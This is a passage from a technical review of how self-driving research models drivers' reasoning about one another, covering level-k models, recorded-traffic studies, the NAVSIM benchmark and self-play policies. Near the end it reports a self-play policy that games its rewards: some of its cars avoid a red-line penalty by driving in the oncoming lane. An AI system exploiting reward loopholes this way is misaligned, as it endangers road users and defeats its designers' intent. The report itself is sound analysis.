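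Recorded traffic would be the hardest test. The drivers' beliefs are unknown, but their next movements are on record, so a researcher could score predictions of braking and steering. The honks would be lost, because the recordings that Nocturne and GPUDrive use contain trajectories and no sound. The researcher would also have to choose scenes carefully, because some cars are missing from the data. Vinitsky and colleagues found that drivers trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation fell well short of human coordination on scenes from such recordings, so a predictor that works on simulated drivers could fail on recorded ones.

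### Predicting a crash and preventing one

The experiment measures how well an observer predicts actions. It doesn't measure whether a car that used those predictions would crash less often.

The observer also has an easier job than a driver. It is outside the scene, so its actions don't change what anybody believes. A car using the same method would have to predict Red while deciding whether to edge forward, which might itself make Red notice the car. The car would also have its own blind spots.

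Hacklines lists collision checks among CARLO's features, so the missing experiment could have been run in the same simulator. The researchers would count crashes and delays from the same starting positions, once with a car that chooses its actions with the nested method and once with a version that uses a predictor needing less computation. A third version should follow a cautious rule that never relies on another driver having seen the car. Hamlet and Crane counted collisions in this way at their T-intersection. Benchmarks for complete self-driving systems, such as NAVSIM, also score the resulting driving, not the predictions behind it.

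### What depth adds

Depth makes nested inference computationally demanding, but the experiment doesn't isolate what depth contributes. Exact inference and random proposals both use level-2 reasoning, as the full method does. ToMnet has no explicit levels, but it also lacks a planner, hypotheses and separate beliefs, and any of these differences could explain its poor results.

A comparison would isolate the effect of reasoning depth if it varied only how much the observer assumes about the drivers' minds. This table applies four observers that differ only in this way to the episode with Green and Red.

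| Observer | What it assumes about Green | Does it expect the honk? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last action | Green will do what it has just done | No |
| Assumes that everyone sees every car | Green wants to turn left and thinks Red knows it is there | No |
| Level 1 | Green sees part of the scene and treats Red's movements as noise | Only if Green honks at drivers in general |
| Level 2 | Green has beliefs about Red's goal and about what Red has seen | Yes |

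The experiment included only the last kind. The third would have taken little extra work to add, because its main parts, the simulated level-0 drivers and the network that infers their goals, already existed from training. The second is the change Baker and colleagues made to their food-truck model. The resulting drop in correlation was much better evidence for modelling beliefs than the full model's high score would have been alone.

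Even so, the setup in CARLO would partly determine the result of such a comparison in advance. The experimenters made the drivers level 1, so a level-2 observer has the right model of them by design, and a level-1 observer has the wrong one and would have to do worse on some steps. The comparison would still show how much worse. If the level-1 observer lost only a point or two of accuracy, all of it on honks and near misses, an engineer could decide whether avoiding that loss was worth the extra computation. If it lost a great deal in ordinary encounters too, nesting would be harder to omit.

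The direction of the mismatch also matters. If real drivers mostly watch the nearest car and don't think about what its driver has seen, a level-2 observer would credit them with reasoning they don't do. It might expect Green to honk at an inattentive Red when a real driver in Green's place would brake. A shallower predictor could be more accurate about such people, and no experiment with level-1 simulated drivers could show this.

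Jha and colleagues stop at level 2. In the published version of the paper, they justify this by saying that level 2 is sufficient for most everyday social reasoning, but they offer no measurement to support the claim.

Predicting some encounters would take level-3 reasoning. Suppose Green has seen Red, and Red knows it, but Green wrongly thinks Red hasn't noticed. Green honks, and Red, who was about to yield anyway, thinks Green is demanding to go first and brakes harder than necessary. To predict that Red will interpret the honk this way, an outside observer needs a belief about what Red thinks Green believes about Red. Nobody knows how often such misunderstandings determine what happens at a real intersection.

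Jha and colleagues treat the minimum useful depth as an open question and suggest training a network to estimate it for each situation. Most encounters would then get a fast, shallow analysis, and the program would add a level only when that was likely to change the prediction. AutoToM already does something similar without training. At an intersection, the hard part would be recognising quickly enough that Red's silence and steady speed require the deeper analysis.

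## How deeply do real drivers reason?

Researchers can't observe how many steps of reasoning a driver takes, so they infer the number from how the car moves, much as they infer the driver's goal. They use this number to predict what the driver will do next and sometimes to argue about how people think. Most of the evidence concerns prediction, and a model can predict well even if it is wrong about how drivers think.

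### Estimating a driver's level

An observer can keep a belief over levels and update it with Bayes' rule after every action:

P(level k | all actions so far) ∝ P(latest action | situation, level k) × P(level k | earlier actions)

The table shows one update of the observer's belief in the go-or-yield game. Level-0 drivers always go, and drivers at levels 1 and 2 choose by softmax with β = 0.1, so they sometimes make mistakes. The observer starts with no information about the driver's level.

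| Driver's level | Starting belief | Chance of yielding | Belief if the driver yields | Belief if the driver goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 58% |
| 1 | 33% | Over 99.9% | 79% | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 27% | 21% | 42% |

A driver who yields is probably level 1. A driver who goes is almost certainly level 0 or level 2, but the odds between those two have moved only from 1:1 to about 4:3. The difference matters if the observer's car pulls out anyway. A level-2 driver went because they expected the observer's car to yield and may brake on seeing that it hasn't, while a level-0 driver was going to go whatever happened.

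The table gives level-0 drivers zero probability of yielding, so a single yield permanently rules out level 0. A careful modeller would give them a small chance of yielding instead.

### Moving to find out

An encounter may be over before a driver's movements reveal their level. Dai, Bae and Isele, in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, therefore built a planner that acts partly to learn it. The planner is a POMDP in which the hidden facts are each nearby driver's level and rationality, the quantity called β above. It searches four steps ahead and adds a bonus to actions that make its belief more certain:

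bonus = φ × (entropy of the belief before − entropy of the belief after)

Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a belief over levels it is the sum of −P(k) × log₂ P(k). The weight φ sets how much learning counts relative to the other rewards. In the table above, entropy starts at 1.58 bits and falls to 0.75 if the driver yields or 0.98 if the driver goes. The planner gains information either way, so it has a reason to provoke a response.

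Dai and colleagues tested the planner in CARLA. A stopped vehicle ahead forces the ego car to merge into a lane of slow traffic. The ego car can change speed, change lane, or shift half a metre towards the other lane without changing speed. Like Green's edging forward, the shift makes little progress but may draw a reaction.

They first checked whether the planner could identify simulated drivers who were level 1 or level 2. With one such driver and one second of computing time, it gave the correct level a probability above 0.5 in 85 per cent of runs with the bonus and 80.5 per cent without. Guessing between two levels would be right half the time, so most of the improvement over guessing came from ordinary watching.

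They then compared the planners on merging in traffic, with 50 runs each for one, two and six other vehicles. The third planner in the table is an earlier one that predicts the other cars' paths with a neural network.

| Planner | Average time to merge, six vehicles | Runs that timed out, six vehicles | Collisions in all 150 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates levels, with the bonus | 10.2 s | 6% | 7 |
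| Estimates levels, without the bonus | 12.6 s | 10% | 15 |
| Neural-network prediction | 31.5 s | 16% | 3 |

The level-k planner was three times as fast as the neural-network planner, but it crashed more often.

The other cars in the merging runs followed a standard formula for keeping a gap to the car in front, and in half of the runs they also yielded when the ego car came close. None of them used level-k reasoning, yet the planner, which estimated their levels, still merged quickly. Presumably "level 1" served as a label for a car that gives way. Dai and colleagues didn't test a simpler planner that estimates only how likely each car is to yield. That comparison would show whether the levels added anything.

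### Learning what drivers want at the same time

Simulated drivers come with known rewards, but recorded ones don't. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the rewards under which the recorded driving was most likely. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, extended it to estimate rewards and levels together:

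1. Guess how much each driver values safety, progress and comfort.
2. Compute the policy that a driver with those rewards would follow at each level.
3. Use Bayes' rule to estimate each driver's level in each recording.
4. Adjust the rewards to make the recorded actions more likely, giving more weight to the likelier levels.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the fit stops improving.

Tian and colleagues used recordings of a forced merge, in which one driver's lane ends and another driver occupies the lane alongside. They trained the method on 30 encounters, had it reproduce 15 new ones, and compared it with two versions that fixed in advance how drivers reason.

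| How drivers reason | Average distance from the recorded paths (lower is better) | Decisions to yield or not that matched the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Levels estimated for each driver | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone reasons one step | 17.38 | 73% |
| Fixed leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

There were only 15 test encounters, so one different outcome would change the last column by at least three points, but the gaps are much larger than that. In one encounter, in the version where everyone reasons one step, both simulated drivers held back until the end of the lane forced one of them to merge. Two level-1 drivers stall in the same way in the go-or-yield game.

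The method assumes that a driver's level stays the same throughout an encounter. But Tian and colleagues noticed in the recordings that some merges seemed to open with a short contest in which each driver tried to take the higher level and dominate. If drivers can change level during a merge, the level is better understood as a negotiating position than as a limit on their thinking.

### Cautious or shallow?

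Different reasoning levels or different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The table gives three explanations for a driver who yields in the go-or-yield game. In the third, the driver reasons two steps but strongly dislikes crossing in front of a waiting car, so going is worth −30 instead of 10.

| Explanation | Expects the other driver to | Value of going | Value of yielding | Chance of yielding |
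|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, ordinary rewards | Go | −100 | 5 | Over 99.9% |
| Level 2, ordinary rewards | Yield | 10 | 0 | 27% |
| Level 2, cautious | Yield | −30 | 0 | 95% |

Suppose the cautious level-2 driver yields three times in a row. An observer who assumes that everyone has ordinary rewards, and who starts with even odds between levels 1 and 2, will be 98 per cent sure that this driver is level 1. An observer who starts with even odds between an ordinary level-1 driver and a cautious level-2 driver will be only 54 per cent sure of level 1. More encounters of the same kind would help this second observer very slowly. Watching the driver at a wide crossing, where passing in front of a waiting car feels comfortable, would help much more, because the cautious level-2 driver would go and the level-1 driver would still yield.

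The merging recordings show the same trade-off. When Tian and colleagues assumed that everyone reasons one step, the rewards they learned for both drivers favoured safety and comfort. When they estimated the reasoning levels instead, the rewards for the driver already in the through lane favoured mainly progress and comfort. They find this plausible, since drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to the others.

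The leader–follower version was less stable. Depending on its random starting point, its estimates had the driver in the through lane mostly wanting either safety or progress. Nobody knows what the recorded drivers wanted, so the recordings can't be used to check which rewards are correct. With simulated drivers who followed the level-k model, the full method recovered rewards close to the true ones, but this shows only that it works when its assumptions hold.

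Like the earlier level-k models, neither estimator allows for a driver who hasn't seen the other car, so both would misread Red's steady speed.

### Recorded turns at a Canadian intersection

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, compared 25 models on one set of recordings. A drone filmed a busy intersection with traffic lights in Waterloo, Canada, capturing 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians. For drivers who were turning left or right, Sarkar and Czarnecki set up a new game every second. Each driver in the game chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting for an oncoming car, and then a path and speed for carrying it out. The models come from three families:

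- **Level 0.** Drivers choose without reasoning about what others want. An optimistic driver picks the manoeuvre with the best possible outcome, and a pessimistic one picks the manoeuvre whose worst outcome is least bad.
- **A mixture of levels 0 and 1.** Some drivers are level 0, and the rest respond to drivers they assume are level 0.
- **Nash equilibrium with mistakes.** Drivers usually choose a manoeuvre that is part of an equilibrium, and serious mistakes are rarer than small ones.

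Within each family, the models differ in how many of the other cars' possible paths a driver considers. A driver might consider only one typical path, or that path plus either the most extreme paths possible or some random variations.

Equilibrium with mistakes fitted best when it assumed that drivers considered the typical path and the extremes. Sarkar and Czarnecki also tested the models on held-out decisions. The equilibrium models predicted these better than the other families did, except that the one in which drivers considered only a single typical path predicted worse than any of the other 24 models. In the models that mixed levels, the drivers split roughly evenly between level 0 and level 1.

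This is evidence against describing these drivers as a mixture of levels 0 and 1. It is weaker evidence about level-k reasoning in general, because none of the models included level 2. Sarkar and Czarnecki also set the reward weights by hand, with half on pedestrians' right of way and a quarter each on progress and distance from other cars. They suggest learning the weights from the recordings in future work, and different weights might have produced a different ranking.

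Traffic lights may also have favoured the equilibrium models, because they largely determine which equilibrium the drivers are in. Green and Red have much less information about which equilibrium applies.

Tian and colleagues argue that people rarely play equilibria, but they didn't test an equilibrium model on their merging recordings. So neither study compares equilibrium play with level-k reasoning that goes beyond one step.

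How well the models fitted depended far more on the situation than on the model. Sarkar and Czarnecki measured fit with a precision parameter, which is high when drivers stay close to the model's predictions. It ranged from 174 to 861 for drivers making a right turn, and from 13 to 28 for drivers preparing to turn left. In all 25 models, precision was lower for drivers preparing to turn left, as Green is, than at any other stage of a turn.

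### What drivers notice about each other

Equilibrium and leader–follower models both need drivers to agree on who goes first. Klein, Sandhaus and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Social Situation Awareness in Driving Interactions*, tested what drivers agree on. They had 85 pairs of people drive through seven intersections in shared virtual reality. The intersections had no traffic lights, and the right of way was unclear. After each crossing, both drivers answered questions about what they and the other driver had done, and the researchers checked the answers against the simulator's records. They analysed 55 pairs, because motion sickness stopped nine and the other 21 didn't complete every crossing or didn't meet at the intersections.

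Ninety per cent of the participants correctly agreed about whether the other driver had changed speed, but only 22 per cent correctly agreed about who had the right of way. The second figure is low partly because Klein and colleagues chose intersections where the right-of-way rule was hard to apply. But those are the intersections where a leader–follower model relies most heavily on drivers knowing the rule.

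Turn signals were of limited use because many drivers signalled and then went straight on. Klein and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have been copying the other driver. A change of speed was the clearest cue, which fits with drivers negotiating mostly through movement. A model that takes the order of crossing from the rules would therefore often assume an agreement that the drivers don't have.

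The questions covered what each driver had noticed and what they expected the other to do, but not what they thought the other expected of them, so the study can't show how often drivers form nested beliefs.

There is some reason to think that people often don't consider what others know. Roth, Marsella and Barsalou (2022), in *Cutting Corners in Theory of Mind*, showed 60 people a character searching a maze for a book. Some participants could see where the book was, although the character couldn't. They mostly explained their predictions of where the character would turn from their own point of view, while those who hadn't seen the book mostly considered the character's. Their predictions also leaned towards the book, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with only 20 people per group. If Green's driver made this mistake, they would assume that Red knows Green is there because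 they know it themselves. The experiment involved no driving or time pressure, so it shows only that the habit exists.

### Two drivers as one system

Another response to Klein and colleagues' results is to model the exchange between drivers directly, as Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) do with a joint model of two drivers in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*. They object to game theory because it assumes that people maximise rewards, it leaves out communication, and most of its traffic models offer drivers only a few discrete actions.

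In their model, each driver has four parts:

1. A plan for the next few seconds.
2. A way of communicating the plan, which can be as simple as carrying it out.
3. A belief about where the other car will be, which the driver updates from what the other communicates.
4. A perceived risk, calculated from the plan and the belief together.

A driver keeps to a plan until the risk passes a personal threshold, then looks for one that is safe enough, without searching for the best. This account replaces the driver's level of reasoning with a tolerance for risk, and who changes plan first determines the order of crossing.

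Siebinga and colleagues simulated two cars approaching a merge. In one run, the cars were on course to collide, and both braked until the slightly faster driver worked out that only speeding up would reduce the risk. That driver went first. In another run, the driver with the higher risk threshold held speed for longer and went first, as one would expect of a bolder driver. But a small change to one of the cautious driver's settings reversed the order, because the cautious driver failed in one attempt to find a new plan and accelerated instead of braking.

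Siebinga and colleagues left a detailed comparison with human drivers to future work, so the evidence is only that the behaviour looks plausible. They did compare one result with published measurements. Their simulated drivers leave a longer gap behind the car in front at higher speeds, as people do, even though the model has no explicit rule about gaps. But the simulated drivers left less than five metres, while people left 12 to 23 metres over the same range of speeds.

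Siebinga and colleagues' criticism of game theory also applies unevenly. The planner of Dai and colleagues doesn't assume perfect rationality, and it retains information about earlier behaviour in its belief about levels. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that some methods estimate part of another driver's rewards during the interaction, but they object that these methods assume the rest is known and don't treat movement as intentional communication. The last objection is the strongest, because a level-k driver slows down only when slowing is the best action against the level below, never to communicate with another driver.

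The simulated drivers don't have nested beliefs either. Each predicts where the other car is going but not why. Siebinga and colleagues suggest adding a theory of mind, so that a driver could also infer the other's beliefs and goals.

Gustav Markkula and colleagues had already modelled a driver meeting a pedestrian by combining theory of mind with evidence accumulation, in which a person collects evidence until there is enough to act. According to Siebinga and colleagues, simple rational models weren't enough, and only complex versions could account for some previously unexplained behaviour. This supports modelling some reasoning about the other person, but it doesn't show how many steps of reasoning people take, and it comes from encounters between a car and a pedestrian.

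### A car that slows for one second

If drivers negotiate by moving, a small movement should change what another driver does. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues tested this in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (2024), putting 19 people aged 22 to 28 in Green's position in a driving simulator based on CARLA. They waited to turn left behind a truck, which then pulled away to reveal an oncoming car 80 metres off. The participants knew the car was automated, and both its front seats were empty. It had the right of way, and they had to decide whether to turn before or after it passed.

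The oncoming car was either 4.5 or 5.5 seconds away. In some trials it kept a constant speed. In others it slowed down or sped up by 4 metres per second over one second and then returned to its original speed. It could also slow down or speed up for two seconds without returning to its original speed.

| What the oncoming car did | Odds of turning first, compared with constant speed |
|---|---|
| Slowed for two seconds | 4.5 times as high |
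| Slowed for one second, then recovered | 1.6 times as high |
| Sped up for one second, then recovered | No clear difference |
| Sped up for two seconds | About half |

The natural interpretation is that drivers took the brief slowing as an offer to let them go. Zgonnikov and colleagues explain it without any beliefs about the other car's intentions. In their model, evidence builds up over time until it reaches a threshold for going or a threshold for waiting. At each moment, the evidence is proportional to:

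time to arrival (in seconds) + 0.005 × distance (in metres) − 6.8

A positive value favours going and a negative one favours waiting. When the car first appears 80 metres and 4.5 seconds away, the value is 4.5 + 0.4 − 6.8 = −1.9, which favours waiting. Drivers still often went. In the best-fitting model, this is because they start two thirds of the way to the threshold for going. Zgonnikov and colleagues attribute this starting point to the instructions, which told participants to turn left in every trial that counted.

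Slowing for a second greatly increases a car's time to arrival. After 1.25 seconds, a car that had kept its speed would be 3.2 seconds away, while the slowed car would be 4.3 seconds away at its new speed. The longer time makes the evidence for waiting much weaker.

Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted the model to data that excluded the two one-second manoeuvres, and it then predicted how often people would turn in response to them. Adding a separate term for the car's acceleration didn't improve the fit enough to justify it. On this evidence, drivers may respond to the brief slowing because it lengthens the gap, without reasoning about why the other car slowed.

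However, participants could press a button when the car's behaviour seemed confusing, weird or unintuitive, and they pressed it mostly when the car kept slowing down after they had decided to wait. A driver who cared only about the gap would have no reason to find that odd, so the participants probably had some idea of what the car should have been trying to do.

The experiment may also have discouraged reasoning about minds, because nobody was in the oncoming car. It included no other explanation for the car's slowing, such as a cyclist ahead, so it couldn't show whether drivers would take one into account.

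### The last seconds before a collision

A driver about to crash has very little time to reason about the other driver. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) explains what people do in that time. Active inference is a theory from computational neuroscience that people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. A driver prefers to make progress, stay in lane and not crash, so an approaching collision is a large surprise.

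The model driver works as follows:

1. The driver judges distance and closing speed from how big the other car looks and how fast it grows. If it grows too slowly, the driver doesn't notice.
2. The driver imagines many paths that the other car could take. Paths that obey the rules of the road get extra weight until the other car starts to break a rule.
3. The driver adds up, moment by moment, how badly the current plan suits these predictions. When the total passes a threshold, the driver makes a new plan.
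4. The driver picks the best plan from a limited number of options.

Schumann and colleagues, some of whom work at Waymo, tuned the model by hand to match how people react to a car braking in front of them and to an oncoming car entering their lane. They then tested it, without changing any settings, against a Canadian simulator study in which people approached an intersection on a green light and a car from the right turned on red into their lane without yielding. The other car either started from a standstill at the stop line or didn't stop at all.

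Both the model and the people avoided most collisions when the car started from a standstill and often crashed when it didn't stop. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's. Schumann and colleagues counted only people's first response to each version of the scene, because participants later began to expect trouble. This left 26 people per version.

When Schumann and colleagues removed the model's expectation that others follow the rules, it avoided nearly every collision at the intersection, unlike the people. When they removed the gradual build-up of surprise, it avoided every collision with the car that didn't stop. In one version of the oncoming-car scene, letting the simulated driver consider ten times as many plans reduced the collision rate from 82 to 52 per cent. If the model is right, people crash partly because they trust others to obey the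 rules, take time to give up that trust, and can consider only a few plans.

None of this requires nested beliefs. The driver in the model has a belief about where the other car will go and assumes it won't react to them. This is enough to reproduce the kind of mistake that Choi's crash investigators called a false assumption about another road user's action. However, the other cars in these studies followed scripts, so drivers couldn't negotiate with them. The results therefore don't show how people reason several seconds earlier, when Green is deciding whether to edge forward and Red could still respond.

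They also support the individual parts of the model better than they support active inference as a whole. Active inference gives drivers a separate motive to seek information, but removing that motive made little difference in these scenes, and Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that without it the model would resemble ordinary planning under uncertainty.

### Predicting without describing thought

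A level-k modeller can accept these results and still defend the model by treating a level as a setting that improves predictions. Nobody thinks drivers calculate exponentials, yet the softmax rule describes their mistakes usefully, and levels might be useful in the same way. The merging results support this defence, because estimating levels reproduced 93 per cent of yielding decisions, whether or not the drivers thought in steps. The planner of Dai and colleagues also supports it, because it merged quickly among cars that had no levels.

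The defence is sound within limits, but a model that predicts behaviour without describing its cause has to be tested in each new situation before it can be trusted there. Schumann and colleagues tuned their model on two scenes and tested it on people in a third. Tian and colleagues tested theirs on more recordings of the same merge, and Sarkar and Czarnecki tested theirs on other decisions at the same intersection. A level-k model tuned on merges could still predict badly at a blind corner, where what a driver has seen matters as much as what they expect others to do.

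Some modellers make claims about how drivers think as well as predicting what they do. Dai and colleagues stop at level 2 because of laboratory findings about how many steps of reasoning people take, and Tian and colleagues describe a driver's level as a measure of cognitive ability. Good predictions alone don't support those claims.

A more direct test would control what each driver can know about the other. In a shared simulator like the one Klein and colleagues used, a wall could block one driver's view until the last moment, and the second driver could see that the view was blocked. Another group would meet the same cars at the same distances and speeds without the wall. If the second driver waited longer or honked more when the wall was there, they would be taking account of what the first driver had seen, which is level 1 in I-POMDP terms. If drivers acted the same in both groups, a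 model based on gaps and speeds would be enough to describe their behavior. Testing for level 2 would be harder, because the experimenter would also have to control what one driver thinks the other has noticed about them.

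## Does explicit recursion improve a self-driving system?

An engineer doesn't need to know whether people reason in levels if a planner that does so drives better. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReWAM*, built level-k reasoning into a neural network that plans from camera images, and the network's score rose with each level up to the fourth. But more than half of its improvement over the system it extends came at level 1, and the surrounding cars in the test couldn't respond to its actions.

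### Levels inside a neural network

ReWAM extends DriveLaW, a world action model, which is a network that forecasts how the whole scene will develop and plans the car's path from that forecast. Models of this kind usually treat other cars as part of the scenery. Ma and colleagues add a second branch that predicts paths for up to ten other road users within 80 metres. Both branches run once per level:

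ego path at level k = ego branch(scene forecast, ego car's state, everyone else's paths at level k−1)

car i's path at level k = other-cars branch(scene forecast, car i's state, everyone else's paths at level k−1)

Each path covers the next four seconds. If Green were the ego car, level 1 might predict that Red will drive straight through, and at level 2 Green's branch would use that prediction to plan a path in which Green waits.

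Ma and colleagues train every level to reproduce what the recorded drivers did, instead of writing down a reward for each driver. They assume those drivers were already in a Nash equilibrium. Because every level is trained to match the same recorded path, an extra level corrects the previous prediction, whereas in the go-or-yield game it would reverse it. Repeated correction would probably produce small, shrinking gains whether or not drivers reason in steps.

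Both branches also share one scene forecast, made from the ego car's front camera. ReWAM's prediction for Red would therefore depend on what Green's camera shows and on Green's planned path, as if Red knew both. The network can learn from recordings how often drivers fail to react, but it has no variable for whether Red's driver has seen Green.

### What each level adds

Ma and colleagues tested ReWAM on 12,146 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded city driving. The paper that introduced it, *NAVSIM* (2024), defines the score for one scene as:

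score = 100 × (no collision) × (stays on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

Every term lies between 0 and 1. Hitting another road user makes the whole score zero if the planner is at fault. The time-to-collision term is 1 if the car keeps a safe margin throughout and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Overall score | No at-fault collision | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
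| DriveLaW (the base system) | 89.1 | 99.0 | 96.7 | 81.3 |
| ReWAM, level 1 | 90.03 | 99.06 | 96.25 | 83.28 |
| Level 2 | 90.48 | 99.25 | 97.13 | 83.44 |
| Level 3 | 90.55 | 99.26 | 97.13 | 83.54 |
| Level 4 | 90.64 | 99.25 | 97.18 | 83.60 |
| Level 5 | 90.64 | 99.29 | 97.18 | 83.64 |

ReWAM scores about 1.5 points higher than DriveLaW, but 0.9 of those points are already present at level 1, so they can't be an effect of depth. They come from the other changes Ma and colleagues made, including the second branch, new training for the planning branch, and the use of other road users' current positions from the dataset's labels. A NAVSIM planner normally gets sensor data and facts about its own car, and has to detect other road users itself.

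Levels 2 to 4 add the other 0.6 points, three quarters of them at level 2. The 0.6 points are about equal to raising 74 of the 12,146 scenes from zero to a perfect score. The kind of improvement fits the idea of anticipation, since level 1 mostly makes the car cover more ground than DriveLaW, while level 2 mostly makes it keep a safe margin in about 107 more scenes.

Even this gain may come from extra training rather than depth, because Ma and colleagues started each deeper model from the trained level-1 model and then trained it further. Giving a level-1 model the same extra training would show how much of the 0.6 points comes from the training alone.

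### Where the gain falls

Ma and colleagues also grouped the scenes by how much the recorded cars interfered with each other's paths, and compared ReWAM with DriveLaW and with DiffusionDrive, another planner without a level-k hierarchy. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows each group's contribution to ReWAM's overall gain over DriveLaW.

| Interaction | Share of scenes | Gain over DriveLaW | Gain over DiffusionDrive | Share of the overall gain over DriveLaW |
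|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | +1.52 | +2.86 | 55% |
| Weak | 15.2% | +1.13 | +1.69 | 11% |
| Medium | 15.2% | +0.60 | +2.77 | 6% |
| Strong | 10.6% | +1.93 | +2.26 | 14% |
| Critical | 4.6% | +4.59 | +2.54 | 14% |

The gain over DriveLaW is largest in the 553 critical scenes, which Ma and colleagues take as strong support for modelling how drivers respond to each other. The results from the other scenes weaken that support, because more than half of the overall gain comes from scenes with no interaction to model. The gain also shrinks from no interaction to medium interaction before it grows.

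DriveLaW was unusually weak in critical scenes, where DiffusionDrive, which doesn't use level-k reasoning, beat it by two points. ReWAM's advantage over DiffusionDrive is slightly smaller in critical scenes than in scenes with no interaction.

All these gains come from comparing ReWAM with other systems, so none of them isolates the effect of recursion depth. Comparing level 1 with level 4 on the 553 critical scenes would isolate it. If recursion works as Ma and colleagues say, most of the 0.6-point gain should come from those scenes. This is possible, since a gain of 13 points there and none elsewhere would be enough to produce it.

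### Cars that can't respond

NAVSIM runs the planner once per scene to produce a four-second path. The simulator then moves the ego car along that path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the paper's words, the planner and its surroundings "do not influence each other".

Suppose a recording shows a driver in Green's position who waited while Red drove through. A planner that pulls out, correctly judging that this Red would have braked for it, hits the replayed Red and scores zero. If the recorded driver pulled out and Red braked, the same decision scores well. The score depends on what the recorded driver did, because the other cars were reacting to that driver.

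ReWAM's levels can therefore raise the score only by helping the planner predict recorded paths. Predicting them is useful, and the recorded drivers were responding to others. But the test can't show that ReWAM understands how others would respond to ReWAM's own choices, which is what reciprocal reasoning means. NAVSIM accepts this simplification so that it can use real camera images. It reports that its scores agreed much better than older measures did with scores from a simulator that calls the planner repeatedly.

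A more basic problem is that the score depends little on other cars. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) took a strong camera-based planner called DrivoR and replaced its view of the scene with information stored from up to ten earlier drives past the same spot. The planner also received the car's current speed, acceleration and route instruction. These inputs could indicate that there was a crosswalk ahead, but not whether anybody was on it.

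| Test | What the other road users do | DrivoR with cameras | DrivoR with memories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | Repeat their recorded movements | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | Keep a gap to the car ahead | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Bench2Drive | Take part in staged encounters in CARLA | 61.0 | 34.7 |
| RealEngine safety tests | Appear where the recording had nobody | 53.8 | 28.1 |

On version 1, which Ma and colleagues used, a planner with no information about other cars scored 91.1, slightly above ReWAM's 90.6. It did so partly by driving cautiously. Its starting speed and acceleration also helped it predict what the recorded driver would do, because a driver about to stop had often already begun to brake.

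ReWAM scored higher than the memory planner on avoiding collisions (99.3 against 98.3) and on keeping a safe margin (97.2 against 95.3), so seeing other cars helps. DrivoR with cameras beat ReWAM by three points on the overall score, and it has no level-k hierarchy either.

Version 2 of NAVSIM lets the other cars react, but only through the usual distance-keeping formula, which doesn't model a driver deciding whether to let another car in. A fair test of reciprocal reasoning needs simulated drivers who respond plausibly when the ego car does something the recorded driver didn't. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests simulators for this by controlling the ego car separately and making it depart from the recording. It uses nuPlan, the collection of drives behind NAVSIM, so a simulator that passed could be used to run ReWAM's depth test on similar streets.

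### Practising against copies

The opposing view is that a planner doesn't need built-in levels, because it can learn to anticipate other drivers through enough practice among them. In self-play, a policy trains in traffic made up of copies of itself. Li's level-k training keeps the surrounding cars' policies fixed, but in self-play those cars improve along with the learner, so there are no separate levels.

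In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a driving policy through self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine, for less than $8,000 at their quoted rate of under $5 per million kilometres. The network has six million parameters and no planner, search or memory. It receives the positions, sizes and velocities of nearby road users but not their goals.

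Each simulated driver also had its own reward weights, for example for avoiding collisions or obeying red lights, and couldn't see the others'. Some drove cautiously, and a few would drive against the traffic. A policy in this setting has to infer what kind of driver it is facing from how that driver moves.

The final policy beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks without training on any human driving. In one, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In a staged test of Green's manoeuvre, the policy turned left when the oncoming car yielded and waited when it didn't.

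Green needs that behaviour, but it shows only that the policy reacts to a car that slows, and a policy could react the same way to a car slowing for a cyclist. The benchmarks are also a weaker test of interaction with other people than they sound, because the surrounding cars in nuPlan and Waymax follow versions of the gap-keeping formula. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but in that test the same policy controlled every other road user and was set to put safety first.

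### Conventions that people don't share

A policy that trains only with itself can settle on any convention that works among copies of itself. In the go-or-yield game, for example, nothing in self-play favors the equilibrium that people use.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found this at junctions. They trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, then staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a yield line. The cars would have collided if both had kept their speed. None collided, but in 59 per cent of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. When they hid the yield lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter, so the cars were coordinating by some other rule. A human driver on the side road would expect to wait, and if the main-road car also waited, neither would go.

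The policy also exploited gaps in its instructions. Some cars avoided the penalty for crossing a red stop line by driving around it in the oncoming lane. Others pulled out to overtake in front of an oncoming car, then stopped facing it and stayed there. Sisask and colleagues say the policy relied too heavily on others cooperating. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and scored far lower in CARLA (29 against 93 on one set of routes), so a larger policy might not have these faults, but it wouldn't learn from scale alone which side of the road people expect to go first.

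A little human driving seems to help a lot. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then ran self-play with a penalty, based on KL divergence, for straying too far from that network's choices. They tested the result among replayed human drivers and counted the collisions it caused:

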